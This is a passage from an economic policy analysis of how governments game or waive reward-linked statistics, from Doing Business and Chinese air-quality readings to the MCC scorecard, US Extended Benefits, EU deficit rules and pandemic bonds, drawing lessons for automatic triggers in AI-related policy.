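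In 2014 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced a campaign to raise the country's rank, initially to 50th. About a month later, the responsible department published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them and cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway, and that the index mainly influenced which reforms he chose.

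Modi's government also ranked India's states on a 98-point plan. In one edition, states run by his party took seven of the top ten places. Those states may have cooperated more, or the government may have favoured its allies. Ministers used the results in election campaigns.

Much less is known about whether firms benefited. Doshi and colleagues cite Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, who compared the formal rules with the World Bank's surveys of firms and found that the rankings were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. In some countries with low ranks for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries. Connections, bribes and understaffed offices can matter more than the official procedure.

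That comparison doesn't rule out some benefit from the reforms, because it measures differences between countries, not what happened after a law changed. An Indian entrepreneur who used to wait 27 days may well have saved time. But a trigger that gave countries access to AI chips for having good rules would reward the part of government that is easiest to change.

### Primary schools gained at the expense of secondary schools

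International education targets may be an example of effort moving towards whatever is measured. In 2000 the United Nations adopted the Millennium Development Goals, one of which was for every child to complete primary school by 2015. There was no similar goal for secondary school.

In a 2019 paper, *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, James Bisbee, James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland examined enrolment in more than 100 developing countries. They found that governments shifted effort from secondary to primary schooling after the goals took effect. The shift was largest in undemocratic countries that published little economic data.

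They argue that voters who can see what a government does already influence how it divides its budget, so an international target changes little. A government with less to fear from its own citizens has more room to please foreign donors. International targets may therefore distort policy most where local newspapers and voters are least able to object.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The goals applied to every developing country at once, so Bisbee and his co-authors had to infer what would have happened without them from earlier trends and from differences between governments. Some governments may have planned to expand primary schools first anyway, which is reasonable because pupils need to finish primary school before they start secondary. It would take many more years of data to tell whether governments were expanding primary schools at the expense of secondary schools or only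 expanding them first.

### Comparing reported growth with lights seen from space

To find false figures, researchers need something to compare them with. Satellites have photographed the Earth's lights at night for decades, and places usually become brighter as they grow richer. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) developed a way to combine this evidence with official growth figures, and recommended giving the two about equal weight for countries with poor statistics. Myanmar had reported far more growth than its lights suggested, and Henderson and colleagues wrote that its government "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth".

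Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, turned that remark into a test, using data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and Freedom House's ratings of how free each country was. In simplified form, the test estimates

ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × ln(lights) × autocracy + other terms.

The other terms account for the direct effect of autocracy, lasting differences between countries and changes that affect every country in the same year. The number *a* measures the usual link between growth in lights and growth in reported GDP, and *b* shows whether that link is stronger in autocracies. Suppose lights grow by 10 per cent in two similar countries, and the democracy reports 3 per cent GDP growth while the autocracy reports 4 per cent. If nothing else explains the extra percentage point, it is probably exaggeration.

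Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, a country that really grew by 2 per cent would typically report 2.7 per cent. After 20 years at these rates, official GDP would have risen by 70 per cent and actual GDP by 49 per cent.

The pattern fits deliberate exaggeration in other ways too. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap between autocracies and democracies was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. The gap appeared in reported investment and government spending but not in private consumption, exports or imports. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that governments avoid inflating figures that others can check. Exports, for example, can be checked against trading partners'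 import records.

Lights and GDP may diverge for other reasons, though. A dam or a motorway adds to GDP when the state builds it but may produce little light, and many autocracies grow through public investment. Martinez found that differences in the make-up of GDP, urbanisation, access to electricity and poor statistical offices did not explain the gap. This makes those explanations less likely, but governments also supply the figures on the make-up of GDP. An autocracy that builds a lot could also show a gap concentrated in investment and government spending without falsifying either figure.

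Berliant and Weiss (2013), in their comment on *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, raise a more basic objection, which is that the model leaves out prices even though light use depends on them as well as on income. If an autocracy raised electricity prices, its lights might grow slowly while its economy did well, and an honest growth figure would look inflated. Subsidised electricity would have the opposite effect and could hide exaggeration.

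The older satellite images are also imprecise, because bright city centres exceed the sensor's range and light spills into neighbouring areas. These errors make estimates for individual countries unreliable, but they would create a false difference between autocracies and democracies only if they varied with the type of government. Martinez's results held up in several checks for this.

The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its existence. The earlier draft, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, put it at 15 to 30 per cent in the most autocratic countries, so the estimate can change a good deal with the data and method. It is also an average, so a donor cannot correct the figures by dividing every autocracy's growth rate by 1.35. Some autocracies may report honestly, and others may exaggerate much more.

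Single countries are hard to judge, as the conflicting findings on China show. Martinez's draft lists it among the countries with the most excess growth, but other researchers have found no exaggeration, or have even found understatement. Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu estimated consumption growth from the share of spending that goes to basic foods, which falls as households grow richer. Their estimates suggest that official figures understated consumption growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s, making the economy look steadier than it was. Smoothing like this could keep a support trigger from activating even if average growth over 20 years were correct, because the trigger depends on the figures for bad years.

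### Incomes just below an aid limit

Governments sometimes gain by looking poorer than they are. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries, offers grants and cheap loans mainly to countries whose income per person is below a limit, which was $885 a year in 2000. A government just above the limit might prefer a slightly lower income figure.

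Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, tested for this by looking for bunching in reported national income near such limits. If countries report honestly, about as many should fall just below a limit as just above it. According to Martinez, Kerner and colleagues found evidence of manipulation in countries that rely heavily on aid.

The evidence is limited because few countries are near the income limit in any year. Governments also don't fully control the figure, because the World Bank converts national income into dollars using its own formula, and an ordinary change in the exchange rate can push a country over the limit. Crossing it doesn't end the aid at once, because the Bank also considers whether the country can borrow elsewhere. That weakens the motive to cheat and should make any cluster of countries just below the limit harder to find.

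Martinez also found that, among countries that began below the IDA limit, the sign of exaggerated growth appeared only after their income rose above it. This fits the same explanation, since they apparently did not exaggerate while they could still lose aid by looking richer. The kind of growth might instead change as countries become richer, but it would be quite a coincidence for this to happen at the limit.

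### Chinese air quality and the "blue sky" limit

Tests near a threshold work much better with thousands of daily readings than with a few dozen countries. From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, on which a higher number meant dirtier air. The central government called any day with a reading of 100 or less a "blue sky" day and used the number of such days to judge local officials, whose own city governments reported the readings.

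In Chengdu in 2007, pollution readings fell just below 100 on 52 days and just above it on none, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, which reported the work of the consultant Steven Andrews. Weather and traffic give no reason to expect more readings of 99 than of 101. If each of those days had been equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of that result would be about one in 4.5 quadrillion. Dirty air tends to last for several days, so the readings are not fully independent, but this does little to make Chengdu's figures more credible.

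In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) applied a formal version of this test to Chinese cities' readings from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities had a suspicious break at the limit. The false readings tended to occur on days when they were hardest to detect. A city can more easily call a slightly hazy day clean than one when residents can barely see across the street.

From 2003 a city needed blue skies on at least 80 per cent of days to qualify for a national environmental award, and the requirement rose to 85 per cent in 2007. In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2013) found a break at 100 in the readings of 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009, and the break was larger after 2003. Award-winning cities that were close to the required number of days were especially unlikely to report a reading just above 100 late in the year.

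In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated on how many days Chinese cities had changed their pollution readings. In outline, they set aside the exact readings near the limit of 100, used the rest to work out the normal spread of pollution, and predicted how many days should have fallen on each side of the limit. Their estimate of manipulation is the surplus of days just below it.

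For Beijing, they estimated that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of reported blue-sky days each year were false, or about 208 days over the decade. An average of about 21 false days a year could easily decide whether the city met a target. In 2007, Beijing aimed for 245 blue-sky days and reported 246. If 4 per cent of those were false, the lowest estimate, the city would have missed its target by about nine days.

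These estimates depend on assumptions about how unfalsified readings would be distributed and how far from 100 the false readings extend. A city might also have produced some of the break honestly, by closing factories on days when the reading was heading for 105, but it would be very hard to control pollution precisely enough to stop at 99 repeatedly. The tests can also miss falsification, because a city that lowered every reading by 10 per cent would show no break at 100.

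Even so, Chen and colleagues found that the index still tracked visibility and satellite measurements of airborne particles. The daily readings remained useful for following pollution over time, but the count of blue-sky days, which officials' careers depended on, was much less reliable. Before the later switch to automatic monitors, an analyst would have done better to ignore the threshold and use the average reading.

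### Looking for false figures in their first digits

Another test needs no outside data. In many collections of numbers, such as company accounts or the populations of towns, the first digit is 1 much more often than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d as

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1 per cent for 1 and 4.6 per cent for 9. Steady growth shows why. If a budget grows by 5 per cent a year, it takes about 14 years to rise from 100 million to 200 million, but only about two to rise from 900 million to a billion. It therefore spends far more time starting with 1. People who invent numbers usually spread the digits too evenly.

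In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Bernhard Rauch and three co-authors applied the test to economic data that 27 EU countries had reported for 1999 to 2009, concentrating on figures relevant to the deficit limit. Greece's figures departed from Benford's law more than those of any other euro country. This agrees with what auditors had found, but Greece's misreporting was already widely known by then, and the test may be less good at detecting misreporting that has not yet been exposed. Belgium's figures also deviated a lot, and it had no comparable scandal.

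Michalski and Stoltz (2013) applied the same law to countries' records of trade and foreign payments. They grouped countries by economic circumstances and found larger deviations among those with fixed exchange rates, large foreign debts or other reasons to fear that investors would leave. This is more persuasive than a result for one country because the deviations were larger where governments had a motive to falsify, but it can't show which government falsified which number.

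The test also misses some simple kinds of fraud. If a finance ministry reports 80 per cent of the true amount for every item of spending, the first digits will still follow Benford's law, because the law holds whatever the unit of measurement. The figures may also pass if the ministry redefines spending to leave out the military. Many genuine statistics, meanwhile, don't follow the law. An unemployment rate that stays between 3 and 10 per cent will often begin with 4, 5 or 6, so Benford's law would be almost useless for checking the unemployment rate, which most AI proposals rely on.

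### Where the models were right and wrong

The Chinese readings closely match the cliff model, because most of the false ones were just inside the limit and there were more of them after the award increased the prize. When a reward covers only one of several tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the kind of substitution that Bisbee and his co-authors found.

But the simplest version of the cliff model predicts that every city close enough to the limit will cheat, whereas about half of the cities showed no suspicious break. The test can miss small changes, so some of these cities may have cheated a little. Others may have had honest officials, or officials who feared a scandal enough to report a failure. The model can include that fear as a fixed penalty for cheating, but it can't predict how large the penalty is in a given city.

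Martinez found more exaggeration in years of low growth, probably because a government in trouble has more to lose from another bad number. The model of a graduated schedule predicts instead that a government will add the same amount to its score in good and bad years, which a fund could then subtract. If exaggeration grows in a slump, a correction based on normal years would be too small when a support trigger matters most.

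Martinez also found that the countries that exaggerated growth most had the fewest elections, independent courts and free newspapers, which many governance indices also measure. This suggests that badly governed countries are often the best at manipulating their figures, which is the case where Frankel and Kartik's weaker response helps most.

The models are least helpful for judging how much must be at stake before a government cheats. Most assume a bonus or prize of known size, without which there is no reason to cheat. *Doing Business* offered no automatic payment to most countries, but presidents set targets for it, and autocracies seem to inflate GDP growth even when no foreign aid depends on it. A government may care about a well-known statistic because of votes, investors or pride. Someone designing an AI tax that rises with unemployment would therefore underestimate the incentive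 to manipulate the unemployment rate if they considered only the tax.

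## The record of automatic triggers already in use

Governments and international bodies have tied money and penalties to published numbers for decades, so we can compare the models with practical experience. Four systems are especially useful for this. An American aid agency selects countries largely by their governance scores, American unemployment benefits last longer when unemployment is high, the European Union limits its members' budget deficits, and the World Bank once sold bonds whose investors would lose money in a pandemic. In each system, officials sometimes disliked the result the number produced, and how they responded matters as much as whether the rule worked.

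### How the Millennium Challenge scorecard works

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is the nearest precedent for an AI policy tied to governance indices, because it decides which countries can receive its money largely based on scores from outside organisations. It opened in 2004 and gives poor but relatively well-governed countries five-year grants, called compacts, which averaged about $350 million in its first ten years.

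MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the current test. Every candidate country gets a yearly scorecard with 22 indicators under three headings: ruling justly, economic freedom and investing in people. The indicators include the World Bank's corruption score, inflation and the share of girls who finish school. MCC avoids data taken directly from a candidate government, although figures on schooling ultimately depend on national records.

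A country passes most indicators by scoring above the median of countries with similar incomes. Three indicators have fixed limits instead. Inflation must be 15 per cent or less, the expert rating for Personal Freedom must exceed 25 out of 60, and the expert rating for Government Accountability must exceed 17 out of 40. To pass the scorecard, a country must pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators, including Personal Freedom and either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability.

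Under the median rule, whether a country passes depends on how the other countries in its group score. Suppose a country's corruption score stays at −0.60 while the median rises from −0.62 to −0.58. The country now fails, although its own score has not changed. It could also pass without any reform if the others got worse. Becoming richer can make passing harder by moving a country into a group with higher scores. An advantage of the rule is that if experts become stricter everywhere, the median falls along with the scores, so the change has little effect on who passes.

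Countries that pass are only considered for selection. A nine-member board chaired by the secretary of state makes the final choice, with five members from the government and four from outside it. The law requires the board to rely on the indicators as far as possible, but the board can also consider newer information, the money available and the prospects for growth.

### Which countries the board accepted and dropped

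Rose and Wiebe's *MCC at 10* found that 93 per cent of the countries the board selected in the agency's first decade met the criteria at the time. The exceptions were Mozambique, once, and Georgia, twice. When the board first chose them in 2004, MCC knew of recent reforms that the data did not yet reflect, and both countries later passed. Critics still saw Georgia's selection as a favour to an American ally.

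The 93 per cent shows that the board usually followed its rule, not that it chose the best-governed countries. Jordan, another ally, met the formal criteria in 2006 despite failing all three democracy indicators, because MCC did not yet require countries to pass any of them. Politics may have helped Jordan, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the board never selected Egypt, which had a similar scorecard and even closer ties to Washington.

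The board's harder decisions came after it first selected a country, because a compact takes years to prepare and the board has to select the country again each year until both sides sign. Among countries that failed the scorecard during this period, Rose and Wiebe list 12 that the board kept and five that it dropped. Timor-Leste and Ukraine are on both lists. Some of the five had serious problems. Timor-Leste, for example, had just been through assassination attempts on its president and prime minister.

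In December 2013, the board of the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) declined to reselect Benin and Sierra Leone, and MCC gave their below-median corruption scores as the only reason. It acknowledged that corruption had not worsened in either country and that several countries with practically the same score had passed. Rose and Wiebe counted 25 of the 56 low-income countries and 15 of the 27 in the next group whose corruption scores were statistically indistinguishable from the median. So for about half the candidates, passing the one compulsory corruption test was largely a matter of luck.

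MCC said all four outside board members would have voted against keeping the two countries, and the board never held a vote. Congress had put outsiders on the board to resist diplomatic favours, and here they defended a number that carried almost no information. MCC also said it would not sign a compact with either country until that country passed. But the data were at least a year old, so most of the period the next scorecard would cover was already over. The Philippines had received the same warning in 2008 and then passed with a score not statistically different from its failing one.

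Rose and Wiebe conclude that noisy indicators are acceptable for choosing new partners, because any transparent rule needs a cutoff, but that ending a partnership should require evidence of a real decline. That seems right, and it matters for AI because a country that loses access to AI chips after building data centres around them would suffer much more than one that never had access.

### Whether the scorecard made governments reform

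MCC hoped that the prospect of a grant would also encourage reform in countries that had not yet qualified. Johnson and Zajonc (2006) looked for this effect in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*, when the agency was barely two years old. According to a summary by the inspector general of the main American aid agency (USAID OIG, 2018), they found that candidate countries reformed about 25 per cent more indicators after MCC was announced than before. Johnson and Zajonc did not consider this conclusive because they had so little data, and they found no improvement in control of corruption, the one indicator that every country then had to pass.

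Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2011), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, returned to corruption with data up to 2008. They expected the incentive to be strongest for countries just below the median, where a small improvement could bring a large grant, so they compared 14 such countries with 48 other poor countries before and after President George W. Bush announced the scheme in 2002. Scores run from −2.5 to 2.5, and higher scores mean less perceived corruption.

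| Average change in score | 2000–02 | 2002–04 | 2004–06 | 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 countries just below the median | −0.12 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| 48 other countries | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Estimated effect of MCC | | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Öhler and colleagues calculated the first estimate by subtracting the change in the other countries' trend from the change in the near-miss countries' trend over the same years. The near-miss countries went from declining (−0.12) to improving (+0.09), while the trend in the others shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Countries far below the median showed no clear response, presumably because the grant was out of reach.

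Öhler and colleagues argue that the effect shrank because the reward did. Bush had promised $5 billion a year, but Congress provided much less, and the first compact took effect only in July 2005. Their explanation is plausible, but all three estimates use the same baseline, 2000–02, when the near-miss countries did badly. By 2006–08 these countries were improving no faster than the others, so the estimate of 0.14 comes entirely from the earlier decline.

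That decline may have been partly chance. The researchers grouped countries by their 2002 scores, so the near-miss group probably included some whose scores were unusually low that year and would have recovered anyway. Öhler and colleagues checked for such a rebound by repeating the exercise with scores from 2000, and found none. This is reassuring, but with so few countries the check could easily have missed a rebound. When they compared the same 14 and 48 countries over four-year periods, removing the Solomon Islands alone cut the estimate from 0.36 to 0.24.

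Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice instead surveyed people who knew how the governments worked. According to Rose and Wiebe, Parks and Rice found that officials in many developing countries often thought about MCC's criteria when considering reforms. This is direct evidence that governments notice the scorecard, but a government can also study the criteria to find the easiest way to pass.

The evidence supports a real response among countries near the threshold in the first few years, but little beyond that. This fits the cliff model, in which only countries close to the threshold find it worth changing their score. The corruption index measures perceptions, so even a real rise in it doesn't establish that officials took fewer bribes.

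### The scorecard since 2025

A reward works as an incentive only if governments expect to receive it. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, told MCC that it would close the agency and end all its agreements, according to CSIS's *Preserve the Dealmaking Capability of the Millennium Challenge Corporation*. Countries that had spent years qualifying had no way to make the United States keep its side of the bargain.

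MCC survived in a smaller form. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million, down from the $830 million Congress provided for 2026. It also describes a new "America First lens" for choosing countries. The board selected Ecuador in December 2025. The *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites the country's strong scorecard, but also the benefits to the United States and the wish to strengthen partnerships in the Western Hemisphere.

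Until October 2025, MCC required a country to pass Control of Corruption, whatever its other scores. A country can now instead pass Government Accountability, which measures elections and political rights more than bribery. Saldinger (2025), in *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria*, reported that the changes loosened key criteria and would let more countries qualify.

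There is a reasonable argument for the change, since the old hurdle excluded countries like Benin because of noise in their scores. MCC also promises to look closely at any country that passes only one of the two indicators. But the new rule does more than correct for noise, which would only have required excusing narrow failures. It also excuses a country with one of the worst corruption scores in its group, as long as its accountability score is above 17.

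Liberia's case shows that a ministry can work on its MCC scores for years and still depend on a question outside the scorecard. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) describes a four-day retreat in October 2026, organised by an "MCC Eligibility Office" in the finance ministry. In November, allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reported that the country had met 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than it needed. But MCC had already explained in its budget request that it was assessing whether a Liberian programme would bring returns for Americans by supporting critical minerals.

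### Unemployment benefits that start late and stop early

The closest precedent for the American AI bills is Extended Benefits, a joint federal and state programme that dates from 1970. Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits adds 13 weeks, or 20 in some cases, in states where unemployment is high enough. The extra weeks make sense because people take longer to find work in a recession, but the programme has two serious design faults.

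One problem is the choice of indicator. The trigger that applies in every state requires the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are claiming benefits, to reach 5 per cent over 13 weeks. Many unemployed people never claim, because they don't qualify, don't know they do or give up on the paperwork. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 finding by the Bureau of Labor Statistics that almost 75 per cent of potentially eligible people did not apply. If only a quarter of the unemployed claim, total unemployment has to be around 20 per cent before the insured rate reaches 5. A larger share claims in recessions, which makes the true gap smaller, but the trigger still depends on how a state runs its benefit offices as well as on how many people are out of work.

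States may also adopt a trigger based on total unemployment, set at 6.5 per cent over three months. Many did not do so until 2009, when the federal government temporarily paid the whole cost of the extra weeks of benefits instead of half. Workers in one state could therefore get the extra weeks while workers in another state with the same unemployment rate could not.

The other fault is a "look-back". Under the usual triggers, the unemployment rate must be not only high but also higher than in earlier years, by 20 per cent for the insured rate and 10 per cent for the total rate. This is meant to distinguish a recession from a region's permanent problems. But if unemployment jumps to 10 per cent and stays there, the benefits stop after two years because the rate is no longer higher than before. Congress let states use a longer look-back from December 2010, but California still lost Extended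 Benefits in May 2012 with unemployment above 10 per cent.

If AI caused a lasting fall in the demand for labour, a rule with a look-back would treat the new level as normal just as families were using up their savings. For AI, this is probably the most worrying flaw in any existing trigger.

Equitable Growth describes the programme's role in recessions as exceedingly limited and counts nine times when Congress passed temporary extensions instead. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which has been with the Finance Committee since July 2025, would fix much of this. It would pay 13 extra weeks of benefits in a state when total unemployment there, or in the whole country, averaged at least 5.5 per cent over three months. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5 per cent, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5, replacing one large jump in benefits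 with four smaller ones.

The Senate bill would also abolish the look-back for the insured rate and the rule that stops a state from restarting Extended Benefits within 13 weeks of their ending. Workers who became entitled to a longer period of benefits would keep that entitlement for the rest of their benefit year, even if unemployment fell below the threshold for it, so a drop of a tenth of a point could not suddenly end anyone's benefits.

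The bill's fast trigger, the half-point rise in national unemployment, would start payments in every state, including those where unemployment had not risen. The trigger would be harder to turn off than on, because the average unemployment rate would have to fall for two months in a row, be below 5.5 per cent and be less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger began. A designer who fears a long slump would want this asymmetry, but it means payments started by a false alarm could continue for a while.

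The fast trigger would probably produce some false alarms. The one in July 2024 would have cost fairly little, because few people use up 26 weeks of benefits when jobs are plentiful. A more awkward provision would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to declare in its monthly report whether the trigger was on. The public would see the result at once, but the agency that measures unemployment would also have to announce that the government owed money because of it.

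### Congress compared with automatic designs

Simulations cast doubt on whether quick automatic triggers for extending unemployment benefits would serve workers better than waiting for Congress. Economists modelled the weekly job histories of individual workers, grouped by state, and applied common proposals for automatic extensions to them. Triggers designed to act at the very start of a recession paid for extra weeks of benefits when labour markets were healthier than they had typically been during past extensions. The temporary laws that Congress passed in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 compared favourably with the automatic designs.

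Timing partly explains this, because an extension does nothing for a worker until regular benefits run out, normally after six months. The recession of 2007–09 began in December 2007, and Congress extended benefits on 30 June 2008, about when the first people to lose their jobs were reaching the end of their 26 weeks. Congress was slower in the previous recession, which began in March 2001, and did not extend benefits until March 2002. Even so, unemployment did not peak until June 2003, so most of the people who would need the extra weeks did not yet need them.

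The simulations are not strong evidence against triggers, however. In them, the common automatic designs cost almost nothing more than what Congress actually did, and a rule would also have given certainty. Judging by results also leaves out the uncertainty people face when their benefits depend on the next vote. Emergency benefits lapsed from early June to late July 2010 while senators argued, and Congress restored them afterwards. When the programme expired in December 2013, about 1.3 million people lost their payments at once, and Congress did not renew it, although unemployment was still close to 7 per cent.

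The comparison also covers only two recessions. In both, Congress wanted to help and voters had seen similar extensions before, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Congress would act promptly on a new AI tax, which rich companies would oppose.

### The deficit limit that ministers suspended

The governments bound by the EU's 3 per cent limit on budget deficits also enforce it. Greece got around the limit for years by misreporting its figures, and France and Germany broke it openly.

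When a deficit is above 3 per cent of GDP, the European Commission starts a procedure in which the finance ministers of the member countries decide whether the deficit is excessive and set a deadline for reducing it. Under the original rules, a euro country that kept failing to act could have to hand over an interest-free deposit, which would normally turn into a fine after two years. As a share of GDP, the first deposit was

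0.2% + (deficit − 3%)/10,

up to a maximum of 0.5 per cent. For a deficit of 4 per cent, about what Germany had in 2003, this comes to 0.3 per cent of GDP, or more than €6 billion.

In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to find that France and Germany had not done enough and to move both to the next stage, which was still several decisions short of sanctions. The proposals failed to win the necessary majority, and the ministers put the procedures on hold instead, against the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The EU's highest court ruled in July 2004 that the ministers did not have to agree on the Commission's proposals but could not replace the procedure with an arrangement of their own. The ruling came too late to change the outcome, and in 2005 the governments rewrote the rules to allow longer deadlines and a wider range of justifications.

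There was a good economic case for leniency. Germany's economy was stagnating, tax revenue falls in a slump without any change of policy, and sharp cuts would probably have made matters worse. A fine would have increased the deficit for which it was imposed. The Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called the rules "stupid" in 2002 because they were rigid.

Leniency depended on which country needed it. Portugal, the first euro country to break the 3 per cent limit, had raised taxes and cut spending to get back under it. Germany, which had pushed hardest for strict rules in the 1990s, got a reprieve with the help of other large countries' votes.

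After the euro crisis, the EU tried to take decisions about budget fines away from ministers. Since 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes to stop it. The first real test came in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had missed their targets. The Commission proposed fines of zero and the ministers agreed, so discretion had moved from the ministers' vote to the Commission's proposal. That same year Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, explained its patience with the French budget by saying "because it is France".

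The procedure does detect deficits. After the financial crisis of 2008, ministers opened cases against all but a few members, and many governments did reduce their deficits, though pressure from lenders makes it hard to say how much the rule contributed. But in the procedure's first 25 years, no country paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The 2024 reform cut the fines sharply, to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, in the hope that ministers would be more willing to impose them. Smaller fines may well have more effect if governments expect to pay them.

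### Bonds that waited for the pandemic to spread

Unlike the first three systems, the World Bank's pandemic bonds did not let officials step in when they disliked a result. The Bank created the scheme after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, when aid had arrived too slowly. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of similar cover. In return for high interest, investors agreed that some or all of their money would go to the world's poorest countries if an outbreak met conditions set out in the contract.

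The scheme could pay out for a coronavirus only once at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, at least 250 people had died, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases in the eligible countries were growing fast enough. Each condition reduced the risk that investors would pay for an outbreak that was about to fade. Together they made early payment impossible, although the scheme was meant to pay quickly.

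Covid-19 met the requirement on deaths within weeks. The waiting period ended in late March 2020, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. In early April, the firm that checked the conditions found that cases were still not growing fast enough in the poorest countries. Those countries had hardly any tests, so the recorded growth depended partly on laboratory capacity. On 17 April, the firm confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition. By then, the world had recorded about 150,000 deaths. The bonds paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

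The bonds had already failed to pay out in one epidemic. From 2018 to 2020, Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo but only a handful in neighboring Uganda, and the contract required 20 deaths in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds' design made them likely to fail in this way.

The bond contract worked as written. Nobody bribed the firm, no minister asked for a delay, and investors accepted their losses without going to court. Private investors would also have demanded much more interest for looser conditions. But the bonds' terms were a poor match for the problem. An AI trigger that waited for confirmed evidence that AI had caused job losses in several industries would risk the same outcome, especially where the statistical office was weak.

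### Why triggers were late, waived or rewritten

The same problems recur across the four systems, although their subjects have little in common.

| System | Unwelcome result | Immediate response | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge scorecard | Partner countries fell just below the median | The board kept most of them and dropped a few | Corruption score no longer compulsory since 2025 |
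| Extended Benefits | Extra weeks started late, or stopped while unemployment was high | Congress passed temporary programmes | Longer look-back from 2010, with further reform pending |
| EU deficit limit | France and Germany broke it | Ministers suspended the procedures | Looser in 2005, stricter voting in 2011, smaller fines in 2024 |
| Pandemic bonds | No payment for Ebola and a late one for Covid-19 | The Bank used other money | The Bank dropped plans for a second issue |

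Designers chose most of these delays. The look-back and the 12-week wait both existed to prevent false alarms, and their designers seem to have thought harder about paying too soon than about paying too late. This is understandable, since funders usually take part in writing the contract or law and the people who will need the payment usually don't. MCC's year-old data are an exception, because nobody chose that delay and redesigning the scorecard couldn't remove it.

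Waivers went mainly to countries with allies among the people applying the rule. Germany needed other ministers' votes and got them, whereas Benin needed the support of four outside board members who had no reason to do it a favour. Nobody waived the conditions of the pandemic bonds, because the investors had a contract and would have had to agree to lose money early. A contract therefore protects a rule well against political pressure, even when the rule is bad.

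Rewriting a rule is harder to judge, because the first version of any rule will contain mistakes that become visible only when the rule constrains someone. Congress was right to lengthen the look-back. The EU's 2005 reform also made the deficit limit more economically sound, but the governments that wrote it included the two that had just broken the old limit. Someone who reads only the new text can't tell whether the change was meant to fix a flaw or to let governments avoid the rule.

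### Whether discretion does better

These cases seem to favour discretion. Congress did at least as well as the automatic designs in two recessions. MCC's board was right about Georgia's and Mozambique's reforms when the scorecard was out of date. It made its clearest mistake when it followed the scorecard too literally with Benin and Sierra Leone. The ministers probably spared Germany a deeper slump.

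The pandemic bonds are the clearest case of an automatic trigger doing worse than officials' judgement. A separate fund in the same scheme, which officials could release at their discretion, paid about $60 million towards fighting Ebola in the Congo while the bonds paid nothing. On 2 April 2020, two weeks before the bonds' conditions were met, the World Bank approved a first round of emergency health projects worth $1.9 billion for 25 countries, nearly ten times as much as the bonds would provide.

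Much of this, though, is evidence against bad rules rather than against rules in general. Extended Benefits relied on a weak indicator, and the bonds made a fast response impossible. A simpler design would have removed much of discretion's advantage. For instance, the Senate bill's 5.5 per cent trigger would not have cut off California in 2012.

Discretion also looks better than it is because its successes are easier to count than its failures to act. Nine emergency laws are on record, but nobody keeps a list of the recessions or regions in which Congress might have helped and didn't. The 1.3 million people who lost benefits in December 2013 are a visible example of such inaction. Before MCC existed, American aid was almost entirely discretionary, and much of it went to strategic partners regardless of how well they were governed. Rose and Wiebe found no egregious case of MCC choosing a badly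 governed country in ten years, a considerable achievement given its noisy scorecard.

The most important factor seems to be whether the people with discretion want the policy to take effect. Members of Congress gain votes by extending unemployment benefits in a recession, and the World Bank wanted to lend in a pandemic, so both acted without a trigger. Finance ministers did not want to punish one another, and they avoided doing so both under a rule that required a vote to impose sanctions and under one that required a vote to block them.

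AI policies differ in how much they need a trigger. Longer benefits for displaced workers would probably become law in a crisis without one, though perhaps after an anxious wait. A tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment, or a limit on how fast they replace workers, has richer and better-organised opponents, so making it automatic would help more. But those opponents would also press hardest for a waiver as the threshold approached, as France and Germany did, and H.R. 10044 gives the Treasury the power to grant one in an emergency.

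## Safeguards against manipulation and how well they have worked

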